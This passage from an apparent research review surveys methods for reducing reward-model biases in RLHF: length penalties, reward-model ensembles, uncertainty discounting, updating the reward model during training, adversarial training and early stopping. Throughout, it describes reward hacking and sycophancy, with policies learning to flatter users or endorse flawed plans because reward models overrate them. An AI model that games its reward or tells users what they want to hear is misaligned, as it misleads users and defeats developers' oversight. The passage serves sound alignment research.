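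A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the author to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model abandoned its answer when a user challenged it.

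### Published fixes rarely report enough to judge them

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing reward-model biases and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm success. The methods in five made the policy worse in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Those in another twelve improved the trained policy's measured quality, but the studies didn't check enough other features. The evidence for the remaining thirteen was too limited to classify them. Many of these fixes may work well, but nobody has shown that they don't move the bias elsewhere.

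The two retests used best-of-64 sampling with five reward models. One tested a method by Zeyu Huang and co-authors that fits a curve to the relationship between score and length, then subtracts it. Across answers to all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-64 sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The selected answers got slightly worse with two reward models, got slightly better with two others and stayed about the same with the fifth.

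The other retested method, by Fein and colleagues, uses long and short answers to find a direction associated with length in the reward model's activations, the same way a persona vector is found. It removes that direction before the reward model calculates a score. In the retest, this improved the selected answers with four of the five reward models and made them worse with the fifth.

Fein and colleagues also used the method to reduce the bias against hedging. The corrected reward models still preferred a direct answer on questions they had ranked correctly, but preferred a hedged one on questions they had got wrong. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for biases towards particular models' writing styles. These may be harder to separate from quality, since agreeing with a user is often right. Penalising agreement with false beliefs avoids that problem if a detector can identify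 those beliefs, but could still affect other features.

### Combining several reward models

Developers can average several reward models' scores, or use the lowest, to try to reduce errors without identifying a particular bias. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They tested both rules and a third that subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

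Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects all three rules:

combined reward = −(1/b) × log(average of exp(−b × score))

This approaches the average when b is very small and the lowest score when b is very large. In between, it is roughly the average minus b/2 times the variance. The table applies each rule to the earlier example, in which an ordinary answer scored 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an odd one scored 3.0, 0.8 and −0.8.

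| Rule | Ordinary answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.00 | −0.21 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| Combined formula with b = 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model to label the training data, then reversed 25% of the labels. With best-of-N sampling, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for variance between the models did not. Combining reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single model. In reinforcement learning, the last two methods also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

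Combining reward models is well suited to handling randomly reversed labels because different models may respond to them differently. The models are more likely to share biases that come from the labellers or the pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models made similar errors. Reward models that differed in their pretraining seeds worked better together than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding more reward models with the same average bias leads to a policy optimised for that bias.

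Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent reward models a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reward models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than 2.

When several reward models share an error, nobody can detect it from their scores alone. If five reward models all score a flattering answer 1 point too high, they give the same scores as five accurate models would if the answer were really 1 point better. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a reliable automatic check. *UMM-RM* (2025) adds that combining reward models often increases the resources needed for training or scoring.

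### Discounting uncertain rewards

A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty, so that developers can give uncertain scores less influence. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this for best-of-N sampling by subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adapts the idea to group relative policy optimisation, which normally treats every score as equally reliable. In tests on three preference datasets, the method led to less reward hacking and better models than the standard algorithm did.

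*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The result comes from simple grid worlds with simulated annotators, so it is weak evidence about language models. The method also assumes that large reward errors occur only where the learned estimates or the annotators disagree. A bias that every annotator shares breaks this assumption, because the reward model can be wrong even where the estimates and the annotators all agree.

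Even when the uncertainty estimates are good, discounting lowers the policy's reward for unusually good answers that are unlike the reward model's training data. The estimates also vary in quality, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares how the design and training of reward models affect them.

### Updating the reward model during training

Another option is to keep adapting the reward model to the policy's latest outputs. New human labels can reveal new errors, and pooling comparisons from every round worked well in earlier experiments. Because labels are expensive, researchers have also looked for ways to update the reward model without them.

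*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* refits the reward model by giving more weight to the original comparisons that most resemble what the policy now writes. This method beat standard training on summarisation and chat. It requires the probability that the starting policy would produce each answer, so it can't easily use comparisons from other sources.

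Huang and colleagues give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and update only a small part of the reward model after each training step. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, this increased the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points with little extra computation. However, the updates treat the highest-scoring answer in each group as the best and the lowest-scoring as the worst. If the reward model overrates a flattering answer, the update may strengthen that error.

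*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new human labels by alternating between training the policy and training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs. The method could also reinforce a bias if the comparisons favour biased answers.

Updating a reward model doesn't necessarily make it unstable. In *Cooper* (2025), a reward model trained alongside the policy stayed about 89.7% accurate on a fixed benchmark. That result rules out a general collapse in accuracy, but the benchmark doesn't measure accuracy on the policy's changing outputs.

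### Training on deliberately difficult examples

Developers can search for outputs that fool the reward model, then train it to reject them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks for responses that one reward model scores above a reasonably good answer, but on which two reward models strongly disagree. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs labelling such a response as worse, then retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks.

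A different search might still have found some. The method relies on disagreement between the two reward models, so it is also likely to miss biases they share. Because the researchers assume that the odd responses are bad, they could teach the reward model to reject some good ones.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested whether adversarial training of a reward model also helps the policy trained against it. Policies trained against the more robust reward models tended to stay closer to their starting points and gave better answers than policies trained against the ordinary reward model. Stronger adversarial training kept policies even closer to their starting points but did not significantly improve their answers over medium-strength training.

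### Stopping early

Stopping training early limits every bias, including those nobody has found. In the business-plan example, stopping at the policy that is optimal for b = 1 rather than b = 4 would keep endorsements of the flawed plan at 15% instead of 45%. But it would limit a useful behaviour with the same starting share and reward advantage just as much.

Developers also need to know when to stop optimising the proxy reward, and they can't tell this from the reward itself. Lamparth and colleagues cite a method by Karwowski and colleagues that chooses a stopping point using a known limit on the reward's error. Such a limit is hard to establish for language models, so developers would usually have to rely on human judgements or another independent measure of quality.

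Stopping training early leaves the reward model's errors in place, where later rounds of training can amplify them. Inoculation prompting also leaves the errors in place, but it is meant to limit what the policy learns from exploiting them.
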